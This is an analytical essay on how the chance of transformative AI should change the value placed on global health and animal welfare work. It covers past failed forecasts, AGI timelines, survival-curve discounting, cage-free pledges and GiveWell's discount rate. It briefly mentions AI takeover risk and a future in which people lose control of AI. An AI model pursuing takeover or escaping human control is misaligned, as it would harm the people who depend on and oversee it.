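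Churchill's chicken appears in *Fifty Years Hence* (1931), an essay about where science would lead. Some of its other forecasts were excellent, including nuclear energy and a kind of video call that would let people join a conversation in a distant room. Churchill said less about how the new foods would win over farmers and shoppers. He assumed that people would hardly notice the change, because the substitutes would be practically indistinguishable from natural food from the start. He also declared the struggle to produce food already won, but only for what he called "the civilized races".

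Russell's forecast resembles the claim that AI must go either very well or very badly, although he wasn't predicting the end of a humanitarian problem. He thought that unless something unforeseeable happened, the world would see one of two kinds of disaster or a world government that held all the major weapons. None of the three came about, as UnHerd pointed out in 2021. Rival states kept their nuclear weapons for decades without destroying one another. This is a reason to distrust short lists of possible futures. It doesn't show that the danger was small, because if humanity had died out, nobody would have been left to count the forecast as correct.

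### Technologies that succeeded

The clearest victory was over smallpox, the only infectious disease of humans that anyone has eradicated, according to volume 100 of the *American Journal of Tropical Medicine and Hygiene*. The world had a vaccine from 1796, nearly two centuries before the last natural case, but the campaign changed in 1967. Its organisers had studied the failure against malaria, according to Nájera and colleagues. They worked through each country's own health system, gave local staff principles to apply instead of fixed orders, kept doing research and went first to places with clusters of cases. The work of smallpox vaccinators did become obsolete, but only because they had completed it.

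Oral rehydration therapy needed less organisation. Parents can treat a child at home with a drink of water, sugar and salts, which replaces what the body loses through diarrhoea. According to 80,000 Hours, this and similar work means that diarrhoea now kills 3 million fewer people each year than it did five decades ago. That is more than the 2 million people killed by wars and political famines in an average year of the twentieth century. Researchers still had to test the treatment, and health workers had to teach parents how to use it.

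Some technologies spread with much less help because users gain enough to pay for them. In rich countries, tractors replaced most working horses on farms because they were cheaper, whether or not farmers cared about horses. M-Pesa, a service that lets Kenyans send money by phone, grew similarly. Fairless, who writes a newsletter about international development, points out that it built on Kenyans' existing habit of trading phone credit. It also received £1 million at the start from the British aid ministry, which the phone company Vodafone matched.

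Fairless contrasts M-Pesa with technologies that aid organisations adopted mainly because they were fashionable. By 2012, so many charities wanted to test health services on mobile phones in Uganda that the government suspended new trials. Many of the services overlapped and could not exchange data, and most never grew beyond a trial. Blockchain, a way of keeping shared digital records, came next. A 2018 review of 43 uses of blockchain in international development found no documented evidence of the results its promoters claimed.

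### Does the past say anything about AI?

In most of these cases, people judged the technology itself fairly well. DDT killed mosquitoes, antibiotics cured infections and growth made Britain rich. But people were too optimistic that somebody would pay for those who couldn't, reach remote households and keep programmes going after the emergency seemed over. Technologies did best without charities or governments when buyers found them worth the money, as farmers did with tractors. Markets do little for families too poor to buy a mosquito net, or for animals such as chickens, which can't buy anything.

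Someone who knew nothing else about AI could treat this history as a base rate, meaning the share of similar forecasts that came true. One simple method, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance that the next forecast will succeed as

(successes + 1) / (forecasts + 2)

The predictions about malaria, infectious disease and Churchill's chicken all failed. With no successes in three cases, the estimate is 1/5, or 20 percent. If we add the American malaria programme and the smallpox campaign, and count the smallpox campaign as a success even though it finished about ten months late, there are two successes in five cases and the estimate is 3/7, or 43 percent. Adding two cases more than doubles the estimate, so the exact number is not very reliable.

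These cases are also unlikely to be a fair sample. Failed predictions by famous people make better stories than programmes that went roughly to plan, and the quotation wrongly attributed to Stewart became famous because it was so wrong. Predictions that seem to have come true can also mislead. Eight years before the Second World War began, Churchill praised a Tennyson poem for correctly foreseeing a "Parliament of man", which he thought the League of Nations had fulfilled.

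A more serious objection is that AI differs in kind from the technologies above, which were all tools that people had to use. With DDT, people still had to raise money, train sprayers and notice that cases in Sri Lanka were rising. AGI could do the intellectual part of all these jobs, and with capable robots it could do the spraying as well. If delivery was the bottleneck every time, and AGI removes that bottleneck, past failures are a poor guide to what AGI will do.

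Churchill made a similar argument in 1931. He wrote that "the past no longer enables us even dimly to measure the future", because science had changed the world more in a century than in the thousands of years before. Almost anyone living through rapid change can say this, so it is weak evidence on its own. But the argument about AGI also rests on a specific thing that AGI could do and earlier inventions could not.

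Keynes's forecast is harder for defenders to set aside because it relied on the combined effect of every invention and all the capital people would accumulate, rather than on one narrow tool. Britain grew about as fast as he expected, but extreme poverty continued elsewhere. A defender can still reply that a fivefold increase over 80 years is tiny compared with what AGI might bring, and that people had to do nearly all the work behind that growth.

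The failures against malaria had different causes, and AGI would not help equally with all of them. It could probably design new insecticides faster than mosquitoes became resistant, and it might have persuaded reluctant households to let sprayers in. It could have spotted the rising cases in Sri Lanka, but officials there already had the figures and could have done so too. It could also have argued against the American decision to stop paying in 1963 and WHO's decision to leave out most of Africa, but the people with the power to make those decisions could have rejected even excellent advice.

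Fairless expects such obstacles to remain. In response to claims that AGI will soon make the problems of poor countries seem small, Fairless argues that these countries face physical and political bottlenecks that require costly commitments to overcome. Whether that will still be true after AGI depends partly on who controls the money and makes the decisions. If governments and donors still do, they can abandon an AI-run malaria programme as they abandoned the one that relied on DDT. If AI systems control the budgets, or make eradication so cheap that nobody needs to vote for it, we can learn much less from the history of DDT.

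## In which AI futures does other work still matter?

Six futures cover most of what people in this debate expect. In 2045, for example, a government might still set its own malaria budget, an AI system might set it, AI might have eradicated malaria, or AI might have caused human extinction. For each future, the table shows what would probably happen to the benefits of work done by then, to the institutions and expertise people have built, and to a career with decades left to run. The table covers only work that helps humans, because animals could fare badly even in a future that is good for us.

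| Future | Good already done | Institutions and expertise | A career still under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress stalls | Lasts | Keep their value | Runs its normal course |
| Governments or companies deliberately slow AI down | Lasts | Keep their value while the slowdown holds | Runs normally while the slowdown holds |
| AI is powerful but spreads slowly | Lasts | Often gain value, because they put AI to use | Continues, with different tasks |
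| AI brings abundance that is widely shared | Lasts, and is worth more to those who live to see the abundance | Help with the handover, then lose most of their use | Loses most of its later impact |
| AI brings abundance held by a few | Lasts unless the few undo it | Matter if they give everyone else some power | May still be needed, with less money behind it |
| People lose control of AI or die | Benefits up to then are real, later ones are lost or at risk | Lost, unless they helped prevent the disaster | Ends or loses its purpose |

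These futures can follow one another. AI might spread slowly for 15 years and then bring abundance, or a slowdown might end in a race that nobody controls.

If progress stalled, people would keep finding uses for existing models, but the graduate with three job offers would have a full working life to become good at malaria control. A deliberate slowdown would look similar for a while. The philosopher Toby Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence and thinks the United States and China could agree to one. Many people doubt that either country could check that the other was complying. Ord points to the Cold War, when the two superpowers sawed bombers in half and left the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them. But he accepts that computing power could accumulate during a moratorium, leaving many developers just below the limit and ready to race once it was lifted. A health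 programme that planned for 30 years of slow AI progress might therefore get only ten.

Radiology suggests what the slow spread of AI might look like. For years people predicted that AI would put radiologists out of work, because it reads images so well. Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, said in a May 2026 interview with Qureshi that employment of radiologists had risen. He said they spend only about a third of their time analysing images, and the rest talking to patients, coordinating with colleagues and deciding whether to trust a scan. Clinics in poor countries could gain in a similar way if AI diagnosed patients and nurses treated them. DDT, too, achieved the most where good malaria programmes already existed.

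Widely shared abundance would end many careers early, but it would also make some past work more valuable. A child whom a bednet saves in 2027 could live to benefit from new cures, and might gain far more years of good life than anyone would count today. Whether people would share the abundance is an open question, even for a company trying to create it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that one question for the company's new institute is how to give everyone a stake in AI-driven growth.

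If a few people control the wealth AI creates, malaria could persist in a world that could easily afford to end it. Todd warned that a single company might come to control an AI workforce larger than today's entire human workforce. Such a company could end malaria if it chose to, but poor families would have little say in that choice.

Losing control of AI would do the most damage to other work, but it wouldn't undo the good already done. A child who had been free of malaria for eight years would still have benefited from those years. In every row of the table, good that has already reached people is safer than a plan that would take 20 years to help anyone.

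### When might AGI arrive?

AI systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. AI has also disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, a famous one in geometry, by connecting two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related.

Several prominent researchers expect much more within a few years. Shane Legg, who cofounded Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, and provisionally at 65 percent (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). His cofounder Demis Hassabis expects AGI, which he defines as human-level thinking across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). His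 company still has several technical limits to overcome (24matins, *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028*, 2026). Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026).

These forecasts are about different events, and none of them gives a date for the end of malaria. Legg and Hassabis work for a company that benefits from high expectations of AI, but that is a weaker reason to dismiss their forecasts than it used to be. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Company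 leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and you would have done well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18. However, a good record over 18 months doesn't prove that the same people can forecast three years ahead.

The speed of AI research matters because AI could speed up its own development. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Todd said that if an AI agent could do AI research, each leading company might have enough chips to run the equivalent of 10 million researchers. That would expand the research workforce about a thousandfold. Progress would not become a thousand times faster, because the companies would still have limited chips for experiments. The research group Forethought thinks five years of progress could plausibly fit into one.

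METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked for signs that AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Its staff spent 11 weeks there, reviewing internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year.

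Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Todd's projection, based on Anthropic's figures, that the company's model Claude will lead its research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

The estimated doubling is uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The figures also come largely from tasks with clear answers.

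Two weeks later METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added longer and more open-ended tasks that need more judgement to its tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially. But METR's staff judged none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

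Companies train models to write code and prove theorems by letting them try repeatedly and rewarding correct answers, which a computer can check. This training is much harder when nobody can define success or when success takes years to confirm, as with choosing a research direction and much of the work in other causes. A computer can test a malaria drug against a model of a protein in minutes, but finding out whether a reform of rural clinics has worked may take five years.

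Ord gives this as one reason to think AGI could be more than a decade away. He says an AI that learned to run a profitable café by the same method would have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first. He adds that companies can't keep multiplying their computing power at the recent rate. And AI keeps passing tests that people thought were the last hurdle, only for another to appear, so nobody knows how many remain.

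In July 2026 Ord's median date for transformative AI was 2038. He defines transformative AI as systems that could take over the world if they had the wrong goals and that at least double the pace of science. His 80 percent range runs from about three years to more than a hundred. He thinks everyone should have a similarly broad forecast, because well-informed experts disagree so much and many of them are very uncertain themselves. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is famous for his short timelines, had a broad forecast. Ord calculated that it gave transformative AI a 28 percent chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, 35 percent during the next, 13 percent during the one after that, and 24 percent later.

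Ord and Kokotajlo made these forecasts before METR's report on Anthropic, which led many people to expect AGI sooner. It would be reasonable to move some probability towards the next few years. But a doubling of speed at one company, on tasks with clear answers, isn't strong enough evidence to rule out AGI arriving in the 2040s.

### Could AI transform the world and leave today's problems in place?

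Dickens thinks AI will either slow down or make the world unrecognisable, and finds it implausible that AI could be transformative while factory farms, parliaments and property rights carry on much as before. This view would rule out the future in the table in which AI is powerful but spreads slowly. It would also rule out most versions of the one in which a few shareholders keep the abundance, because Dickens doubts that anyone's shares would still be worth anything.

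The argument rests on Dickens's point that AGI would replace human judgement in politics as well as in science. Dickens expects that even if AI stopped improving at the level of a very able person, unemployment would approach 100 percent and the political order would probably collapse. But Dickens expects AI to keep improving, with superintelligence following soon after AGI.

To show how strange this would feel, Dickens borrows Kokotajlo's analogy of someone in England who lives through the years from 1520 to 2020 in what seems like five years. At the end of the first year, people still read by candlelight and travel by horse. The fourth year brings railways, the telegraph, electric light, cars, aeroplanes and the First World War. Anyone with a five-year plan to improve the care of coach horses would have to abandon it.

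Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two computer scientists, take nearly the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity as normal too, so the label doesn't mean that AI is unimportant. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy as well, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators are cautious. On this view, the middle that Dickens rules out is the most likely future, and it could last for most of the graduate's career.

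Critics replied that people have adopted AI much faster than electricity, and that sufficiently capable AI could itself do the work needed for its adoption. But the two camps disagreed less than it seemed. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan, Kapoor and several of the people behind *AI 2027* agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until far stronger systems existed, and that such systems would not be normal if they came soon.

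This removes much of the conflict with Dickens, who accepts that AI progress may slow down. A long period of useful but limited AI fits both accounts. METR's latest results didn't settle the matter. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and that a fuller understanding would need much more work.

The two sides still differ over how quickly the world would change once AI could do nearly all intellectual work. Ord compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant university graduate, who may be cleverer than everyone at a law firm but doesn't yet know its clients or its culture. Some of that knowledge can only come with time, because even many copies of an AI can't learn from events that haven't happened yet. He thinks AI might need another six months to 20 years before it could do senior jobs, depending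 on the job. Dickens could reply that a world with millions of such graduates would already be very strange after six months.

Dickens is persuasive about plans that assume revolutionary science alongside the politics of 2026, since anyone proposing them needs to explain why politics would stay the same. The claim that the middle can't last is harder to support, because AI would have to overcome physical, legal and social delays almost everywhere at once. The Industrial Revolution, the usual yardstick for transformative AI, left Britain with terrible poverty and disease for generations. Dickens would say that AGI will replace judgement, whereas steam engines replaced muscles. This real difference makes a middle lasting a century unlikely, but it doesn't exclude one of five or ten years.

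An intervening period of five years would be long enough for other work to matter. At the 2024 rate, malaria would kill about 3 million people in that time. Although five years is short by historical standards, it could contain most of the good that someone who hands out bednets will ever do.

### Which future should someone plan for?

One reader agreed with Dickens that animal advocates probably underrate how strange the future could be, but doubted that this should change much about how they spend their money. The reader thought research into such a future was unlikely to produce usable advice. So a future can be likely and still give someone little reason to prefer one plan to another.

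A plan's expected value is calculated by multiplying the probability of each future by the good the plan would do there, beyond what would have happened anyway, and adding up the results. If two plans would do equally well in some future, that future doesn't affect the choice between them, even if it is the most likely one.

Suppose the graduate has decided to work on malaria and has two options. She can join the net charity, where her work helps families within months, or she can join a health ministry and spend ten years rising to a post from which she could reform rural clinics. This example uses invented numbers and, to simplify the arithmetic, groups the six futures into two: a fast one, in which AI transforms health care or causes a catastrophe within those ten years, and a slow one, in which it does neither.

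| Plan | Good done in the fast future | Good done in the slow future | Expected value if the fast future is 60% likely | Expected value if the fast future is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net charity | 10 | 20 | 14 | 11 |
| Health ministry | 0 | 60 | 24 | 6 |

If the fast future has a 60 percent chance of happening, the graduate should still choose the ministry. Her work there would do good only in the slow future, but it could do enough to outweigh the lower probability. The two plans are equally good at 80 percent, where each is worth 12, and at 90 percent she should choose the net charity.

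The flipping point also depends on how much good she thinks she could do through the reforms. If they would achieve 30 units instead of 60, the flipping point falls from 80 percent to 50 percent, and the net charity wins both columns, including the one the ministry won before. She may know more about her chances in the ministry than about the date of AGI, so she could learn more from talking to people who have worked there than from reading another forecast.

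Todd applies similar reasoning to careers in AI. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he described three scenarios:

- Staff at the leading companies are right. They automate AI research within a couple of years, and AGI may follow between 2028 and 2030.
- The staff are somewhat too optimistic. Bottlenecks and slower growth in computing power delay automated research until the early 2030s.
- Current methods stop working or become too expensive to scale up, and progress levels off, perhaps for several decades.

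Some people argue that everyone should act as if the shortest scenario were true, because the world would be least prepared for it and each person who helped would matter more. 80,000 Hours estimates that only about 1,000 people work on keeping AI aligned and under control, and that for many other risks from AI the number is in the tens.

Todd accepts that this is important, but points out that a student who starts university now may not have graduated by 2029. Someone who spends ten years rising through government might then be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. He therefore thinks younger people should generally plan for the medium scenario. People who are already established have less to gain from more preparation and can concentrate on the short one.

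He describes the best year to aim for as the point where a person's growing ability to help crosses the falling value of each contribution. More precisely, it is the year when the product of the two is highest. Suppose another year of preparation lowers the value of help by 10 percent. If that year makes someone 30 percent more able to help, they should keep preparing, because 1.3 × 0.9 is 1.17. If it makes them only 5 percent more able, they should stop preparing, because 1.05 × 0.9 is less than 1.

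The same reasoning can lead an experienced person to plan for a future they think unlikely. Suppose a senior health official could move into AI policy tomorrow, and would do 100 units of good there in the fast future and 10 in the slow one. Staying in public health would do 10 units in the fast future and 40 in the slow one. The official should move if the fast future is more than 25 percent likely. Even if the official and the graduate agree that it is 60 percent likely, the official should leave public health and the graduate should join the ministry.

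Ord worries that too many people who try to do good are betting on AI arriving early. In a comment on the forum thread *Propose a debate topic* (Tremlett, 2026), he wrote that preparing for early AI had become "less of a hedge and more of a full-on bet". Even if people had the right median date, he argued, they would be doing too little for the half of cases in which AI arrives later. He limited this criticism to effective altruists and perhaps people in AI safety and governance, since he thinks most politicians and citizens make the opposite mistake. He wants people to specialise rather than each prepare for every date, so that those who can achieve something now do it and those with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years take it.

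Someone who replied to Ord on the forum put the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25 percent within two and a half years and 50 percent within five. The commenter still thought most people should focus on short timelines, partly because work designed for them tends to remain useful if AI comes later, while work designed for long timelines is less useful if AI comes early. In the example, nets likewise help in both futures, while the ministry career helps in only one. But at 60 percent, if the graduate chose nets for that reason, she would give up 10 of the 24 units she could expect from the ministry.

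## How much is work worth if AI may cut its effects short?

The graduate compared her two malaria jobs by splitting the future at a single point ten years away. But most projects do a little good every year, and AI could interrupt them in any of those years. A survival curve accounts for this by giving the probability, for each year, that the conditions a project relies on still hold. A mosquito net, for instance, helps only if the family using it is still alive and malaria is still common where they live.

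Let S(t) be that probability in year t, and b(t) the good the project would do in year t without any disruption. Let r be the share of the benefit that survives the AI transition. In year t the project does its full b(t) with probability S(t), and r × b(t) otherwise, so

Value = sum over all years of b(t) × [S(t) + (1 − S(t)) × r]

If r is 0, the transition wipes out everything the project would have done afterwards. If r is 1, AI makes no difference. Some benefits grow in a world with advanced AI, so r can also be more than 1.

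S(t) differs from the probability that AGI hasn't arrived yet, because even once an AI can do any office job, a bed net stays as useful as before until something changes in the village where it hangs.

### A net and a career

If the chance of disruption is 10 percent a year, then S(t) = 0.9^t, and there is a 50 percent chance of disruption within 6.6 years, or by about the middle of 2033. Because benefits arrive throughout the year, it makes sense to evaluate S(t) at the middle of each year.

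A net that lasts three years has a 95 percent chance of still being needed in the middle of its first year, 85 percent in its second and 77 percent in its third. If r is 0, the net keeps 86 percent of its value, the average of these three chances.

Suppose the graduate trains for five years and then does the same amount of good every year for 35 years. S(t) has fallen to 59 percent by the time she starts work and is below 2 percent by the time she retires. Her career keeps only 16 percent of its value, and two thirds of that comes from her first ten working years. If r is 0.3, she recovers 30 percent of the value she would otherwise have lost, which raises the share her career keeps to 41 percent.

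| Yearly chance of disruption | Even odds of disruption within | Net, r = 0 | Net, r = 0.3 | Career, r = 0 | Career, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 96% | 97% | 53% | 67% |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 86% | 90% | 16% | 41% |
| 30% | 1.9 years | 61% | 73% | 1% | 31% |

The net does fairly well in every row. The career depends heavily on both numbers, and at 30 percent a year nearly all its remaining value comes from r. Someone considering a long career with very short timelines should spend less effort on refining their estimate of the date and more on working out what would survive.

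The table also shows how much of her career's value she would lose by delaying it to train. At 10 percent a year, a five-year delay removes 41 percent of that value, so the training has to make her about 70 percent more effective to make up for it. At 3 percent, an improvement of about 16 percent would be enough.

Which row is realistic depends on when transformative AI arrives and how fast it would affect the project. Conrad, who funds alternatives to meat, writes of a 25 to 60 percent chance of transformative AI within five years. If the chance is the same each year, that is about 6 to 17 percent a year. Ord's median of 2038 implies just under 6 percent a year.

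Few people forecast the same chance of transformative AI every year, although that assumption is convenient. If it hasn't arrived by 2045, most people will conclude that it is harder to build than they thought and lower their estimate for 2046. A flat 10 percent a year leaves out this decline, so it discounts the distant future too heavily.

For the same reason, someone who is unsure of the rate shouldn't just average the possible rates. Forum user OscarD made this point in *GiveWell misuses discount rates*, which objects to using a single best guess. Suppose the graduate thinks 3 percent and 30 percent are equally likely. The average rate is 16.5 percent, at which her career keeps 6 percent of its value. But if she works out the career's value at each rate and then averages the two values, it keeps 27 percent, because it keeps much more of its value at the low rate.

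### How long does a cage-free pledge last?

When a company pledges to stop buying eggs from caged hens, the hens benefit only while the company exists, sells eggs and keeps the pledge. Šimčikas, a researcher whom the advocacy group Anima International paid to evaluate its work in Poland, estimated that a typical pledge has 26 years of impact. For each year, he compared how many of a company's eggs would be cage-free with the pledge to how many would be cage-free if nobody had campaigned professionally. He then multiplied the differences by a survival curve and added up the results.

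His survival curve falls by 1.5 percent a year until 2049, by 2.5 percent a year from 2050 to 2150, and by 1 percent a year after that. At those rates, a pledge has a 50 percent chance of still being relevant after 37 years. The threats he considered include human extinction, the collapse of society, cultivated meat, and animals bred not to suffer. He relied partly on a forecast that people would slaughter about as many chickens in 2052 as now, but only 12 percent as many in 2122.

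Vaintrob and West thought this curve took too little account of AI and proposed one with a median of 9 years, though they called it oversimplified and didn't strongly endorse it. They describe their approach as "10% per year", but a flat 10 percent yearly risk gives a median of 6.6 years, and a median of 9 requires a flat rate of about 7.4 percent. The 9 may actually be the mean, since a pledge facing a 10 percent yearly risk survives for 9 complete years on average, or the risk may start low and rise.

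The pledge loses less of its value than the drop from 37 years to 9 suggests. As a rough check on his own estimate, Šimčikas suggests treating a pledge as bringing change forward by about 30 years, because the European Union might ban cages by around 2055. Over those 30 years, his survival curve gives about 24 years of expected benefit, compared with about 12 at a flat annual rate of 7.4 percent and about 9 at a flat 10 percent. The pledge therefore loses between half and a little over 60 percent of its value, rather than three quarters, because it would have added little benefit after 2055 anyway.

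These figures all assume that a pledge does no good after AI transforms the world. Vaintrob and West defend this assumption, in effect setting r at about zero unless someone has a specific reason to expect the benefit to last. Lewis Bollard, a longtime funder of farm animal advocacy, challenged them with six possible outcomes for a McDonald's cage-free policy by 2050:

1. No physical humans are left.
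2. People eat entirely different food.
3. People eat similar food but no longer want McDonald's.
4. The world changes radically and McDonald's survives.
5. AGI turns out to be more like the internet.
6. AGI never arrives.

The policy could still matter in the last three, and Bollard didn't see why they were much less likely than the first three. West replied that a world where McDonald's had no human workers would already be very strange. Companies use a 40 percent rise in egg prices as an excuse to abandon their pledges, so a complete upheaval would give them an even better one. And if AI found a more profitable way to produce eggs than cages, the company could keep its promise without helping any hens.

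Dickens, who expects a sharp break, gave the first outcome 65 percent, the second 15 percent and the absence of AGI 15 percent. A flat rate applied for decades can be even more pessimistic. The flat 10 percent curve falls to 7 percent by 2050, and Dickens's estimates give the policy a better chance than that of mattering then.

Michael St Jules, another commenter, pointed out that the policy might survive but achieve little. If automation makes shoppers rich, they may buy cage-free eggs anyway, or accept a law that requires them. So r should count only changes that would not have happened without the pledge.

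Laws may last longer than corporate promises. In the comments on Šimčikas's evaluation, one reader cited a study of more than 800 policies that American states put to close referendums since 1900. Passing a policy made it over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or 100 years later, and the yearly risk of repeal fell as policies aged. The reader doubted that this pattern would hold, given how uncertain the future is. But the study suggests that for a law already in force, AI rather than ordinary politics would have to account for most of a 10 percent yearly discount.

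Projects lose less value if they take effect sooner. *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?* points out that even a fall in demand for meat takes time to reach farms, perhaps 18 to 22 months for cows and less for broiler chickens. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Vaintrob and West's post, estimated the loss for the Shrimp Welfare Project, which supplies machines that stun shrimp before slaughter. He assumed that a donation takes about 19 months to have an effect, which then lasts ten years. Ignoring everything more than five years away leaves 34 percent of the value, and ignoring everything more than ten years away leaves 84 percent. Assuming a constant 10 percent yearly risk instead leaves about 52 percent.

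Grilo himself would use 3 percent, because he expects full automation of remote work to take about 20 years. Vaintrob and West suggest the ten-year cut-off as a crude alternative to a curve. They feel fairly strongly that advocates should discount for AI in some way, but they are unsure how much this would change their priorities.

### GiveWell's discount rate

GiveWell, which recommends charities by how much good they do per dollar, faces a similar problem with deworming. Pills that rid children of parasitic worms are cheap, but GiveWell expects the benefits to come only when those children grow up and earn more. It discounts those future earnings by 4 percent a year.

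OscarD (2022), in *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, broke this rate into its parts:

- 1.7 points because people will probably be richer later, so extra income will matter less to them.
- 0.9 points for benefits that compound over time, such as better nutrition and less stress.
- 1.4 points for events that might stop the benefits from arriving, such as a catastrophe, political instability or a major change in the economy.

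The last part is in effect a survival curve. At 1.4 percent a year, the chance of disruption reaches 50 percent only after 49 years. OscarD compared this with a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who at the time gave transformative AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2040, 18 years away. Solving (1 − x)¹⁸ = 0.5 for the yearly chance x gives 3.8 percent. The same calculation gives 1.9 percent for a survey of 738 experts whose median date was 2059.

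Using Cotra's timelines, OscarD suggested an overall rate of about 7 percent, which leaves some room for risks unrelated to AI. That rate would cut the cost-effectiveness of deworming by 45 to 46 percent. A rate of 5 percent, closer to the survey's timelines, would cut it by 19 percent.

Two or three points matter a lot when benefits last for decades. Suppose treatment raises a child's income for 40 years, starting eight years from now. Raising the discount rate from 4 to 5 percent cuts the value of that income by about 20 percent, and raising it to 7 percent cuts it by about 46 percent, close to OscarD's figures. If GiveWell replaced its 1.4 points with the yearly chance implied by Ord's 2038 median, the rate would be about 8.2 percent and the loss about 57 percent compared with 4 percent.

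SoGive, another charity analyst, found almost the same sensitivity. Adding one percentage point to the discount rate lowers the estimated cost-effectiveness of SCI, a deworming charity, from 13.5 to 11 times that of giving people cash, a fall of 18 percent. Joshi, who wrote most of SoGive's review, tentatively recommended a rate of 4.8 percent, mainly because he put the risk of catastrophe at 2.3 percent a year. He warned that further evidence could easily change that estimate. Even a 46 percent cut would leave SCI about seven times as cost-effective as cash, so deworming would become less attractive relative to other programmes, but not useless.

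When Kokotajlo asked on the forum about short timelines, GiveWell said that a discount rate of 10 percent would lower the estimated benefits of all four of its top charities, which distribute malaria nets, malaria medicine and vitamin A or encourage vaccination. But it didn't expect the list to change. These charities prevent deaths as well as raising later earnings, and the 4 percent discount rate applies only to the earnings. Deworming would look worse because its estimated benefits depend so heavily on earnings.

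The 4 percent figure was still under discussion in January 2026, when Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, published assessments of an earlier review of it. One criticism was that GiveWell's rate is higher than it looks. GiveWell measures income on a logarithmic scale, on which a 10 percent rise counts the same for a poor person as for a rich one. As incomes grow, a fixed number of extra dollars becomes a smaller percentage of a person's income. Discounting the logarithmic gains by 4 percent a year is therefore equivalent to discounting dollars by more than 7 percent. The 7 percent rate that OscarD proposed would apply to the logarithmic gains, so it would discount dollars by even more.

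In its earlier review, *A review of GiveWell's discount rate*, Rethink Priorities spent less time on the 1.4 points for disruption than on other questions, partly because that work seemed less likely to lead to major recommendations. So the part of the rate most relevant to AI has had relatively little scrutiny. Meanwhile, GiveWell has become more interested in raising incomes. According to GiveWell's *Expanding Our Search for Cost-Effective Ways to Reduce Poverty*, it created a team in September 2025 to look for programmes that make extremely poor people better off.

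### Why saving lives and raising incomes respond differently

Using a single discount rate means counting every disruption as a loss. That is right if AI kills everyone, because neither a longer life nor a higher income would be worth anything. But if AI makes people rich and healthy, extra income matters less and being alive matters more. St Jules made this point in reply to OscarD, and would discount life-saving work only for the risk of extinction or a global catastrophe, plus the small chance that AI would have saved the same person before the donation did.

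In the model, the two kinds of work have different values of r. Suppose AI has a 70 percent chance of turning out well and otherwise kills everyone. If a year of life after a good transition is twice as good as a year today, r for a saved life is 0.7 × 2, or 1.4. At a 10 percent yearly risk of disruption, saving a child who would live another 60 years is worth about 134 percent of its ordinary value. If years after the transition are only as good as today's, r is 0.7 and saving the child is worth about 75 percent of its ordinary value. An income gain that would last just as long but has an r of 0 is worth about 16 percent of its ordinary value.

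An income gain might not have an r of 0, though. If deworming adds $100 a year and AI multiplies everyone's income by ten, the $100 matters about a tenth as much on GiveWell's scale. If deworming instead makes people 10 percent better at their jobs, they might earn 10 percent more at the higher wages, and the gain would keep its full value, but only as long as people still earned wages.

*Cleo Nardo's quick takes* models the same choice. A donor with $5,000 can save a five-year-old in Zambia from malaria, or give $1,000, about a year's salary, to each of five families in Kenya. The benefit to each person is the increase in the logarithm of their total lifetime welfare. An ordinary life lasts 80 years at one unit of welfare a year. With probability p, superintelligence arrives in 50 years, after which people live to 1,000 and enjoy 1,000 units a year. Nardo says these numbers are made up.

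Without superintelligence, saving the child raises their lifetime welfare from 5 units to 80, a benefit of log(80) − log(5), or 2.77. With superintelligence, the child's lifetime welfare reaches 950,050 units, and the benefit is 12.15. The cash doubles the welfare of ten adults, but with superintelligence that gain is tiny compared with the welfare that comes later.

| Chance of superintelligence | Benefit of saving the child | Benefit of the cash |
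|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.77 | 6.93 |
| 50% | 7.46 | 3.47 |
| 100% | 12.15 | 0.00053 |

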